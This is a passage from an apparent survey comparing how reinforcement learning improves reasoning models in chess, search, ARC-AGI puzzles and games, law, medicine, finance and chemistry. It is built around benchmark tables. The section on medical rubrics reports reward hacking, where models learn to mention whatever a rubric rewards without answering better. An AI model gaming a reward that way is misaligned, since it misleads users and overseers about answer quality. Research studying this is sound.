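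The researchers then tested basic chess knowledge. In one test, each model was given a position and one to five moves, and had to write the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. In another, it had to pick the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned models scored between 52% and 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The base models scored between 13% and 43%, so far below 50% that they must often have failed to give a usable answer.

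Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models learned too little chess in pretraining and that reinforcement learning could not make up for it. They suggest that mathematics improved so much in other studies because pretraining text contains so much of it. Their explanation is close to the sharpening argument. Chess also has an excellent checker, so the result counts against the view that easy checking is enough.

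Their experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, because they never changed the pretraining text. The chess scaling experiments did change it, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. Hwang and colleagues also cite ChessLLM, a language model fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of complete games, which reached 1788 Elo without search. Game records contain no explanations, so general models may lack exposure to chess positions rather than worked solutions to chess problems.

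The plateau is low, but the gain may not be small. Picking at random among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. If the models started near that level, they gained more than 20 points, which is more than Guru's smaller model gained in mathematics. The models remained weak at chess, but we can't tell from their final score alone whether reinforcement learning helped them less there than it does in other domains.

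In line with this diagnosis, *ChessArena* (2025) first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on conversations about chess rules and tactics, then on selected games between language models, and only then applied GRPO.

### A search agent

Searching a large collection of documents is a third kind of task with few written solutions. People publish what they found, but they almost never publish the queries they tried, the results they skimmed or when they changed course.

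*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) trained a search agent on two such tasks. In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent searches about 100,000 web documents for the one person or thing that meets several conditions. In TREC-Biogen, it writes a short report that answers a biomedical question, drawing on 26.8 million abstracts. The agent's only outside tool is a search function, and it can summarise its own history when that grows too long.

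The starting model was GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that had already had extensive post-training. An agent explored each collection and wrote its own questions and answers, guided by a few examples. The starting model then tried the questions, and the team discarded those it always or never answered correctly. After a round of training, the improved agent wrote and attempted new questions for the next round. This part of the training used no human search records.

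| Version | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | TREC-Biogen (%) | Average on four other search tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44.7 | 66.0 | 51.2 |
| Trained on BrowseComp-Plus | 59.6 | 68.0 | 51.3 |
| Trained on TREC-Biogen | 42.2 | 85.0 | 53.3 |
| Trained on both | 58.5 | 80.2 | 53.7 |

Training on either task raised its score by 15 to 19 points but barely raised the score on the other. Guru's logic puzzles and tables showed the same pattern.

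*KARL* argues against sharpening. It uses max@k, the best score among *k* attempts, because reports can earn partial credit. After three rounds of training on TREC-Biogen, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen. Each round raised scores across the whole range of *k*, whereas pure sharpening would have raised them mainly at small *k*.

This is a large shift, but it doesn't prove that the agent can do things the starting model couldn't. Each question has about seven expected facts, and the score depends on how many of them a report contains, so an agent that writes more complete reports every time will raise the curve at every *k*. The test also has only 65 questions, and sixteen attempts are too few to rule out rare successes.

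The Databricks team also tracked individual BrowseComp-Plus questions, none of which had been used in training. The trained agent solved, at least once, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts. The starting model would have solved some of these by chance if it had tried again. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all sixteen attempts, and a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen more. Measuring how much of the 37.2% is luck would require a second set of attempts by the starting model. The trained agent became unreliable on only 6.4% of the questions that the starting model had always solved, and it still solved each of them at least once.

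Another of the team's experiments suggests what the agent learned. They let one model run the search and another write the summaries of its history. The figures are BrowseComp-Plus scores:

| Model that searches | Summaries by GLM 4.5 Air (%) | Summaries by the trained agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 44 | 54 |
| Trained agent | 46 | 57 |

Better summaries alone raised the score by 10 points, and better searching alone raised it by 2. So most of the improvement on a task with almost no written solutions came from summarizing, a skill that people have documented very well. Summaries of search histories are a special case, but a language model has read many other kinds of summaries. A defender of sharpening can reasonably cite this result as support, but must again accept that written coverage of one domain can improve performance in another.

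*KARL* is less clear evidence about the role of checking answers. The answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question is easy to compare with a reference, but a language model has to judge which facts a biomedical report contains. Training improved results on both tasks, and the gain was larger on the biomedical reports, where the check is less exact.

### Coloured grids

ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed so that solvers cannot prepare for them. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In the first two versions, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid within two tries. The puzzles need no language or specialist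 facts, and each has its own rule.

A puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, might show several grey shapes with holes in the first grid of each pair, next to a small key that matches numbers of holes to colours. In the second grid, each shape has the colour that the key gives for its number of holes. The solver has to work out what the key is for, count the holes and ignore the sizes of the shapes. For every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public found the solution without training.

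Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to over 90% in little more than a year:

| Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.0 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54 |
| Early 2026 | Three commercial models combined | 72.9 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 |
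| December 2026 | Fields Model, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25 |

These figures come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so small gaps between them mean little. Contest entries have to run offline, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that in 2025 they had four modest graphics processors. These limits exclude the large commercial models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the latest contest. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the top score and says that the system used open-source AI.

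### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small, abstract, turn-based games that a player must explore to discover the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People built all 135 games by hand and kept out the cultural knowledge that a model would usually rely on, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The same analysis found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could beat a level without learning the game, and so failed to build on that success in the next level.

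One game, tu93, is a kind of maze. The player first has to find out how to move and where to go. Later levels add guards, with their own combat rules, and then moving patrols. The player gets no on-screen explanation of any of this. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with the median person who completed the level, so random trial and error earns little even when it eventually works.

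When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure for longer.

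Faisal gives the scores from December 2026. The standard software still separates the models clearly, while the adapter brings the two that have a reported score close to the maximum:

| Model | Standard software (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

### Why these rises are not measured gains

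The ARC-AGI scores come from finished products that differ in many ways, and the products' developers have not published results for the same base model without reinforcement learning.

The base models also changed. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the result of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. In *AI #197*, thezvi notes that OpenAI has also released a measure of its base models' perplexity (how badly they predict text) over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. This suggests that the base models have changed more than a little.

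Developers may also have trained on similar tasks. In the 2025 contest they did so openly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winning system, NVARC, learned from 266,000 generated puzzles. For commercial models the evidence is indirect. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as bare grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code, so its training data must have included material about the test. ARC Prize could not tell whether this was deliberate, or how much it helped.

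A private test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but a model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles can still do well on new ones. Such practice also provides machine-generated coverage where human writing is lacking, as it does for the rare programming languages.

Some of the largest jumps came from changes to the software around the model, without any new training. A program from the company Poetiq, which makes a model check and revise its answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one six-level game with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its earlier reasoning was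 preserved and its history condensed.

With the standard software, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% at "max". With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". Scores with the standard software evidently depend a lot on how well a model keeps track of what it has already learned. Reinforcement learning may have taught Astra to explore and plan, but the published scores don't show how much.

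### Knowledge and a checkable signal

In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize combined the two explanations. It argued that reasoning systems can reliably automate a type of task, without any new science, if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the task and the task provides a signal that a program can verify.

In the technical report, Chollet and colleagues place the required knowledge "in the pretraining corpus", while the earlier report places it in the model. The difference matters because a developer can add knowledge after pretraining, for example by fine-tuning on generated puzzles. Only the wording about the corpus comes close to the claim that gains depend on what people have written, and even that wording refers to knowledge of the task, which is broader than worked solutions.

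Read strictly, ARC Prize's position is that the two conditions together are sufficient. In other passages, ARC Prize goes further and describes the performance of reasoning systems as tied to their knowledge, which makes knowledge a limit as well.

ARC-AGI-2 supports the claim of sufficiency. The 2025 report concluded that models already had what they needed for this format and that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem. A year later, the winning contest score had risen from 24% to 91%. The puzzles also allow a partial check, because a proposed rule is worth trying on the new grid only if it reproduces every example pair.

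ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with the idea that models are limited by what they know. Its designers chose games that models should know as little as possible about, and ARC Prize expected that solving them would require new ideas. The score of 0.50% at launch was consistent with that expectation, but six months later a model reached 62.7%. Perhaps developers generated thousands of similar games and trained models on them, in which case the models did acquire the knowledge first, though not from human text. Or perhaps the models had become good enough at exploring that they no longer needed to know the type of game in advance. Developers have not disclosed enough about their training to show which explanation is right.

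Astra's behaviour suggests that a model may also be able to draw on existing solutions by turning an unfamiliar game into a familiar programming problem. Astra wrote down the state of a game in a compact algebraic shorthand and planned its moves in the same notation. When ARC Prize tested it in a different setup that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for tu93, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. Programmers have published many maze solvers, although nobody had published a solution to tu93. GPT-5.4 used Python in a similar way to produce Brainfuck.

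If that counts as knowledge of the task, the position still holds, but it becomes hard to name a task that would refute it, because almost any game with fixed rules resembles something people have programmed. The position would be easier to test if someone measured a model's knowledge beforehand, as Hwang and colleagues tried to do in chess, and used the result to predict which games it would learn. Their finding remains the clearest evidence for the position, since models with little knowledge of chess improved only partway even with a nearly perfect signal. But those models were small, and nobody has repeated the experiment on a model the size of Astra.

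Very small networks can solve some of these puzzles without any text. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle with random parameters, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier.

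These networks can only solve grid puzzles, and their designers built many of their own ideas about grids into them. They show that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that a model has drawn on human writing, but they don't refute a claim about how reasoning models learn, because they are not reasoning models. The contest rules require winning teams to publish their code, so their systems are more useful than the commercial models for finding out how much of a score comes from pretraining, from generated puzzles and from practice on the puzzle at hand.

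## Released reasoning models in law, medicine, finance and science

Courts have published reasoned judgments for centuries, doctors publish case reports, and financial analysts write at length about companies. If a large written record is enough, reasoning models should improve a great deal in law, medicine and finance. They should improve less if easy checking matters more, because a program can rarely verify whether a legal argument or a treatment plan is sound.

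These fields probably have fewer worked solutions than the amount of text suggests, though. Court judgments usually leave out abandoned arguments, and a case report may give the diagnosis and the test that confirmed it without explaining why the doctor ordered that test first. Because such texts often state conclusions without the steps that led to them, small gains in these fields would refute only the cruder idea that any large body of writing is enough, not the idea that worked solutions matter.

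### Eighteen open models

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open reasoning models with the models they were built from. Fourteen had been trained on mathematics, code or both, two on finance, one on following instructions and one on chat. None had been trained specifically on law or medicine. The 16 tests included LegalBench for law, FinBench for finance, and PubMedQA and MedQA for medicine. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, and MedQA contains exam questions for doctors.

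To judge whether a difference was more than chance, they used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two models across several tests while keeping the results of each test separate. It yields a common odds ratio,

θ = Σ N · A_after · (1 − A_before) / Σ N · A_before · (1 − A_after),

where the sums run over the tests, *N* is the number of graded answers in a test and *A* is the accuracy on it. A value above 1 means improvement. On a single test, a rise from 50% to 60% gives (0.6 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5. The researchers ran two small mathematics tests, AIME and AMC, 16 times and counted every run. That makes the results on those tests look more certain than they are, since 16 attempts at one question are not 16 questions.

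On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domain of training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. All of that rise comes from the two larger versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, which gained 30 and 25 points in code. Without them, accuracy in the training domain fell by an average of 0.2 points. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder. Although Alibaba built it for programming, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.5% on the coding test MBPP before this training, so most of its answers were probably in a form the test couldn't use.

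The averages also give the most weight to the tests with the most questions. Outside code, the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model's average score fell by 23 points, even though its GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. The average fell because the model's score on LegalBench, a very large test, dropped from 61.7% to 17.5%.

Individual tests are therefore more informative. The table covers the eleven models that trained on mathematics, code or both and did not start from Qwen2.5-Coder. Gains are in percentage points:

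| Test | Field | Median gain | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 5.7 | −1.3 | 12.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 2.3 | −21.4 | 11.5 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 2.0 | −1.6 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code | 1.8 | −4.3 | 7.8 |
| FinBench | Finance | 0.5 | −25.4 | 22.3 |
| PubMedQA | Medicine | 0.4 | −11.2 | 22.4 |
| LegalBench | Law | 0.1 | −27.2 | 3.1 |
| MedQA | Medicine | −1.9 | −24.1 | 2.7 |

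The typical gain was small in mathematics and code and close to zero or negative in the other fields. This fits Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the gains from training on mathematics and code don't carry over to less structured subjects. But seven of the eleven models started from versions that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so their figures measure only what a last round of reinforcement learning added. Any improvement in legal or medical reasoning from the earlier training would already be included in their starting scores.

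The largest losses are weak evidence about legal or medical ability. Skywork-o1-Open, an 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA, a multiple-choice exam. Guessing would score much higher, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

Both finance models scored about 4 points lower on FinBench after training. One of them started from Qwen3-14B, which was already a reasoning model, and its AIME score fell from 67.5% to 22.1%. The training seems to have damaged that model's general abilities, so its FinBench result can't show how much a model could gain in finance.

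### Training on one subject at a time

Because the released models differ in so many ways, the same team also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All three runs used GRPO with the same settings and 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code, and one on reasoning questions from a mixture of other subjects. Scores are percentages:

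| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

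Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but training on code did little for mathematics. Among the released models, Hu and colleagues found that gains in each subject carried over to the other, but only two of the five models trained purely on code improved on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark.

LegalBench scores hardly changed in any of the runs. If the model had a lot of unused ability in law, and training sharpens such ability, then unrelated training should have raised the scores somewhat, as Cheng and colleagues found for mathematics. The lack of improvement suggests either that the model had little unused legal ability or that LegalBench depends more on knowledge than on careful reasoning.

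Training on the mixture of other subjects didn't help with law, finance or MedQA either. The problems had answer keys, and a manual check of 100 rewards found 97 correct. The average reward rose during training by 71% of its starting value, far more than in the other two runs, so the model evidently learned to answer its training questions. This result counts against the view that a reliable check is enough, though such a small model may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, since its starting score on MedQA was close to chance.

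Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the reasoning is across subjects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step as, for example, planning, execution or verification. They compared the mixtures of steps using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixtures are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the less structured subjects, and 0.69 between code and those subjects. The similarity between mathematics and code may help explain why mathematics training improved code, but it can't explain why code training did so little for mathematics, because the divergence is the same in both directions.

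The result in medicine was very different in another of their runs, where the same mathematics training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MedQA score from 20.1% to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model that much medicine. It probably learned to put its answers in the right form, or to make better use of medical knowledge it already had.

The scores also vary considerably between runs. Hu and colleagues list two versions of the Qwen model after one pass through the mathematics problems, one scoring 87.1% on MATH500 and the other 72.6%. Differences of two or three points between training subjects therefore mean little.

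### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

An early comparison by subject appeared in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which set o1 against GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Besides the GPQA science questions, the tests included MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine. The figures are accuracy at one attempt:

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 65.1 |
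| GPQA, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 33.3 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

The difference was over four times as large in physics as in biology, even though all GPQA questions are multiple choice and so equally easy to check. Physics textbooks contain many worked problems, which fits the sharpening argument. Physics questions also tend to need more calculation, so skills from mathematics may have carried over. The biology figure is less certain because it comes from only 19 of the 198 questions.

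o1 outscored GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, so the improvement was not confined to mathematics and science. It also answered almost every question correctly on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, according to the Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1 Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress*. The LSAT tests reading and logic, however, and requires no knowledge of law. When people compared answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred an early version of o1 for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing and language tasks.

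These differences do not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI mostly ran o1 with the maximum amount of thinking and has not disclosed how the rest of o1's training differed from GPT-4o's.

DeepSeek disclosed more about R1, but if R1 writes a better legal answer than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, the improvement could still come from any of several training stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and then fine-tuned it again on both reasoning and other material. A second round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, puts the second fine-tuning set at about 800,000 examples. R1-Zero is easier to compare with V3 because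 it skipped the fine-tuning.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Many newer models can answer with or without visible reasoning, which allows a comparison within one model. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, prompted 15 models to answer MMLU questions directly, and then to reason before giving a final answer. They split the change in accuracy into two parts:

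change = r_c · (share wrong at first) − r_o · (share right at first).

Here r_c is the proportion of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and r_o is the proportion of right answers that it makes wrong. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ 32B got 77.7% of answers right when answering directly. Reasoning corrected 54.6% of its errors, which added 12.2 points, and made 5.5% of its right answers wrong, which removed 4.3 points, for a net improvement of 7.9 points. The ordinary Qwen model of the same size improved by only 1.5 points, mainly because it corrected just 33.9% of its errors.

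The benefit of reasoning varied widely by subject. The figures are in percentage points:

| Subject | Average of 15 models | Qwen 32B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 13.9 | 22.7 |
| Physics | 11.5 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| Chemistry | 8.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 |
| Economics and business | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Philosophy | 1.8 | 3.8 | 19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | 0.5 | −1.1 | 4.6 |
| Law | −0.9 | −2.3 | 10.5 |
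| Political science | −3.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low averages in subjects such as political science and history to missing knowledge. If a model hasn't learned a fact, reasoning can't supply it and may change a correct first guess to a wrong one.

QwQ's results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation in law. Reasoning lowered Qwen's accuracy there by 2.3 points but raised QwQ's by 10.5, a difference of almost 13 points. In mathematics, the difference was about 9 points. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a pattern, and their training may have differed in other ways, but a model that reasons well can evidently do better on many legal exam questions.

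Models also don't always follow an instruction to answer directly. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that on MMLU's humanities questions, which include law, Qwen3-32B went beyond a bare answer in 95.5% of cases when told not to reason. All four models in the study did this less often in science and mathematics. Comparisons that rely on such an instruction may therefore understate how much reasoning helps in law, because the model still partly reasons when told not to.

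Some of the low figures come from tasks that require little reasoning. *ContractEval* (2025) tested how well models find the clauses in commercial contracts that bear on particular legal risks. With thinking on, Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters got lower F1 scores, which penalise both missed clauses and false finds, and sometimes included irrelevant clauses. The task mostly requires careful reading, so the result doesn't show how well the models would handle a legal argument. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), summarising an earlier benchmark, also associates simple factual questions with little benefit from reasoning, and algorithms, arithmetic and formal logic with a large benefit.

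*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) found the smallest differences between two separate models, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, on common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation. A larger version of Google's Gemini also improved least over a smaller one on humour, common sense and causal reasoning. These tasks may be hard to improve by any method, so small gains on them don't necessarily show a weakness specific to reasoning training.

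None of these comparisons directly measures what reinforcement learning added. As *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) points out, Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model. The developer's training may also have improved the answers Claude gives without thinking, in which case the comparison would miss part of the gain. Or training could make a model rely on thinking and do unusually badly without it, which would make the gain look too large.

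### Grading medical answers against a rubric

Developers can partly make up for the lack of an answer key by writing a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. A second language model then uses the rubric to grade each attempt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using these grades for reinforcement learning in fields where a program can't verify the answer.

In medicine, HealthBench has the best-known rubrics. It is a benchmark of 5,000 health questions and conversations with criteria from experts, each worth a positive or negative number of points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points. In an invented example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for explaining the risk, and subtracts 6 for suggesting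 a wait until morning. An answer that advises emergency care and explains the risk, but also suggests waiting, scores (10 + 5 − 6)/20 = 45%.

Training with rubrics can produce large gains by this measure. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes two medical models built from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT through fine-tuning and rubric-based reinforcement learning. One answers directly and the other thinks first. The table gives their gains over Gemma in the same mode, in percentage points:

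| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 18.92 | 27.68 |
| HealthBench Professional | 12.28 | 17.21 |
| Four multiple-choice medical tests | 0.17 to 2.49 | −0.16 to 0.26 |

Before this training, thinking improved Gemma's score on HealthBench Hard by only 0.85 points. Afterwards, the thinking model scored 9.61 points higher than the non-thinking one. A researcher who had only compared Gemma with reasoning on and off before the training would have concluded that reasoning hardly mattered for these questions. The model apparently needed practice using its reasoning for medicine.

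Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain. One specialist version's scores rose after fine-tuning and again after each of two rounds of rubric-based training. The flat multiple-choice scores suggest that the models didn't learn much new medicine. They may have become better at applying what they knew, or at including what rubrics reward.

The second possibility is a serious concern because a model trained on a rubric can learn to mention everything that might earn points, whether or not it makes the answer better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this behavior in medical training with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 90% of the criteria in its custom rubrics rewarded including something, and about 9% rewarded leaving out something undesirable. The same patterns appeared more weakly on HealthBench, as one would expect, since a larger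 share of its criteria (22.5%) concern what an answer should leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a different kind of rubric to reduce such exploitation.

The risk is greatest when the training and test rubrics share a style. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, uses 4,000 HealthBench questions for training and the other 1,000 for testing. Memorised answers won't help a model on the new questions, but it can still learn what HealthBench's experts tend to reward. Blind comparisons by doctors who hadn't seen the rubrics would be better evidence of improvement.

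### ether0 and chemistry

Chemists, by contrast, publish many molecules, reactions and measurements, but they rarely write out how to design a molecule step by step in a notation a language model can use. However, a program can often check the result.

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, tested this combination at FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Their model, ether0, has 24 billion parameters and is based on Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. The team trained it on 640,730 problems and tried to use only molecules that chemists had made. The model reasons in English but writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for instance, is written CCO, which shows its two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom but omits the hydrogen atoms.

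In one kind of problem, the model must find a molecule that has a given chemical formula and contains a particular group of atoms. For the formula C₂H₆O and an alcohol group, CCO is correct. COC has the same atoms in a different order, but it is an ether and has no alcohol group. A program can distinguish the two immediately. During part of the training, an answer like COC earned half a point for matching the formula.

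The table lists six of the 18 kinds of task and how much reasoning helped, judged against a version of ether0 that trained without it:

| Task | Problems | Check | Benefit of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a formula | 18,738 | Program | Marked |
| Match a formula and include given groups | 74,562 | Program | Marked |
| Turn a chemical name into a structure | 74,994 | Program | Modest |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 61,205 | Program | Modest |
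| Complete a partial structure | 74,990 | Program | None clear |
| Change a molecule's solubility | 115,977 | Predictive model and program | None clear |

Training began with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks, so Narayanan and colleagues kept traces with wrong answers as long as the final structure was valid and the reasoning was relevant. After Mistral's model shortened them, 14,021 traces remained. The researchers used these to teach the model to reason about molecules and write its answers in SMILES. They did not report what would happen without this step, so it may have sped up training without being necessary.

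Next, they trained seven specialist models with GRPO, each on one task or a group of related tasks. They fine-tuned a single model on the original traces and 186,010 correct, reasonably argued solutions from those runs. Finally, they trained this model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning.

Accuracy improved significantly on all the tasks during the specialist stage, although it often started very low. The finished model, ether0, was the most accurate on every task that required writing a structure, ahead of general models, specialised chemistry models and four human contractors who could use only a drawing program. It reached 70% on reaction prediction after 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, a specialised network, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions and stayed below 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller set.

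The large number of problems helps explain how training could start with such a low success rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 590 of 74,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a correct one. That is several times as many as were nearly always enough in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle games. But up to 90% of the groups in a batch could provide no training signal, so Narayanan and colleagues kept reusing problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers.

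Large gains from so few written solutions support the explanation based on checking. The traces provided some worked examples, but many reached wrong answers, so reinforcement learning must have found most of the correct solutions. As with Fortran and formal proof, a defender of sharpening can reply only that the base model may have learned the individual steps elsewhere, in this case from ordinary chemistry texts.

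ether0 did less well on properties that no program can calculate reliably, such as a molecule's scent or toxicity. For these, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from experimental results. ether0 scored 50.1% on them, slightly below o1's 52.2%. They were also just as easy to check, so checking alone can't explain the weaker result. There were only about 16,000 of these questions, and a model can memorise a single correct option more easily than it can memorise all the molecules that would satisfy an open-ended request. Scent and toxicity may also be harder to work out from a structure than a formula is.

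The checks on some open-ended tasks rewarded molecules with undesirable structures, so the team filtered these out before fine-tuning and gave a bonus for better molecules late in training. The final model lost its ability to chat and follow general instructions, so it is a good example of a large gain within a domain but not of broader improvement.

### Missing checks and missing steps

Medicine offers the best evidence that poor checking had limited reasoning models' progress in these fields. Gemma had presumably been trained on a great deal of medical writing before KMed's developers began, but thinking barely improved its answers to hard health questions. Training it against rubrics made thinking more helpful, without a larger collection of case reports.

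However, a rubric can supply reasoning as well as check answers. For example, a doctor's criterion that a good answer should ask about breathlessness provides part of the reasoning that a case report often leaves out. A model can learn from thousands of such criteria which questions doctors consider important. Gains from rubrics are therefore consistent with both explanations. An experiment could help separate them by giving one model only an overall grade from doctors and another the same grade plus the individual criteria.

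A rubric for a legal argument would require lawyers to agree on what a good argument contains, and opposing lawyers may reasonably disagree. QwQ's result suggests that reasoning can help with legal questions that have an answer key. But an exam question usually supplies the relevant facts, whereas a lawyer in a real case must work out which facts matter, and a published judgment may mention only the facts the judge chose to include.
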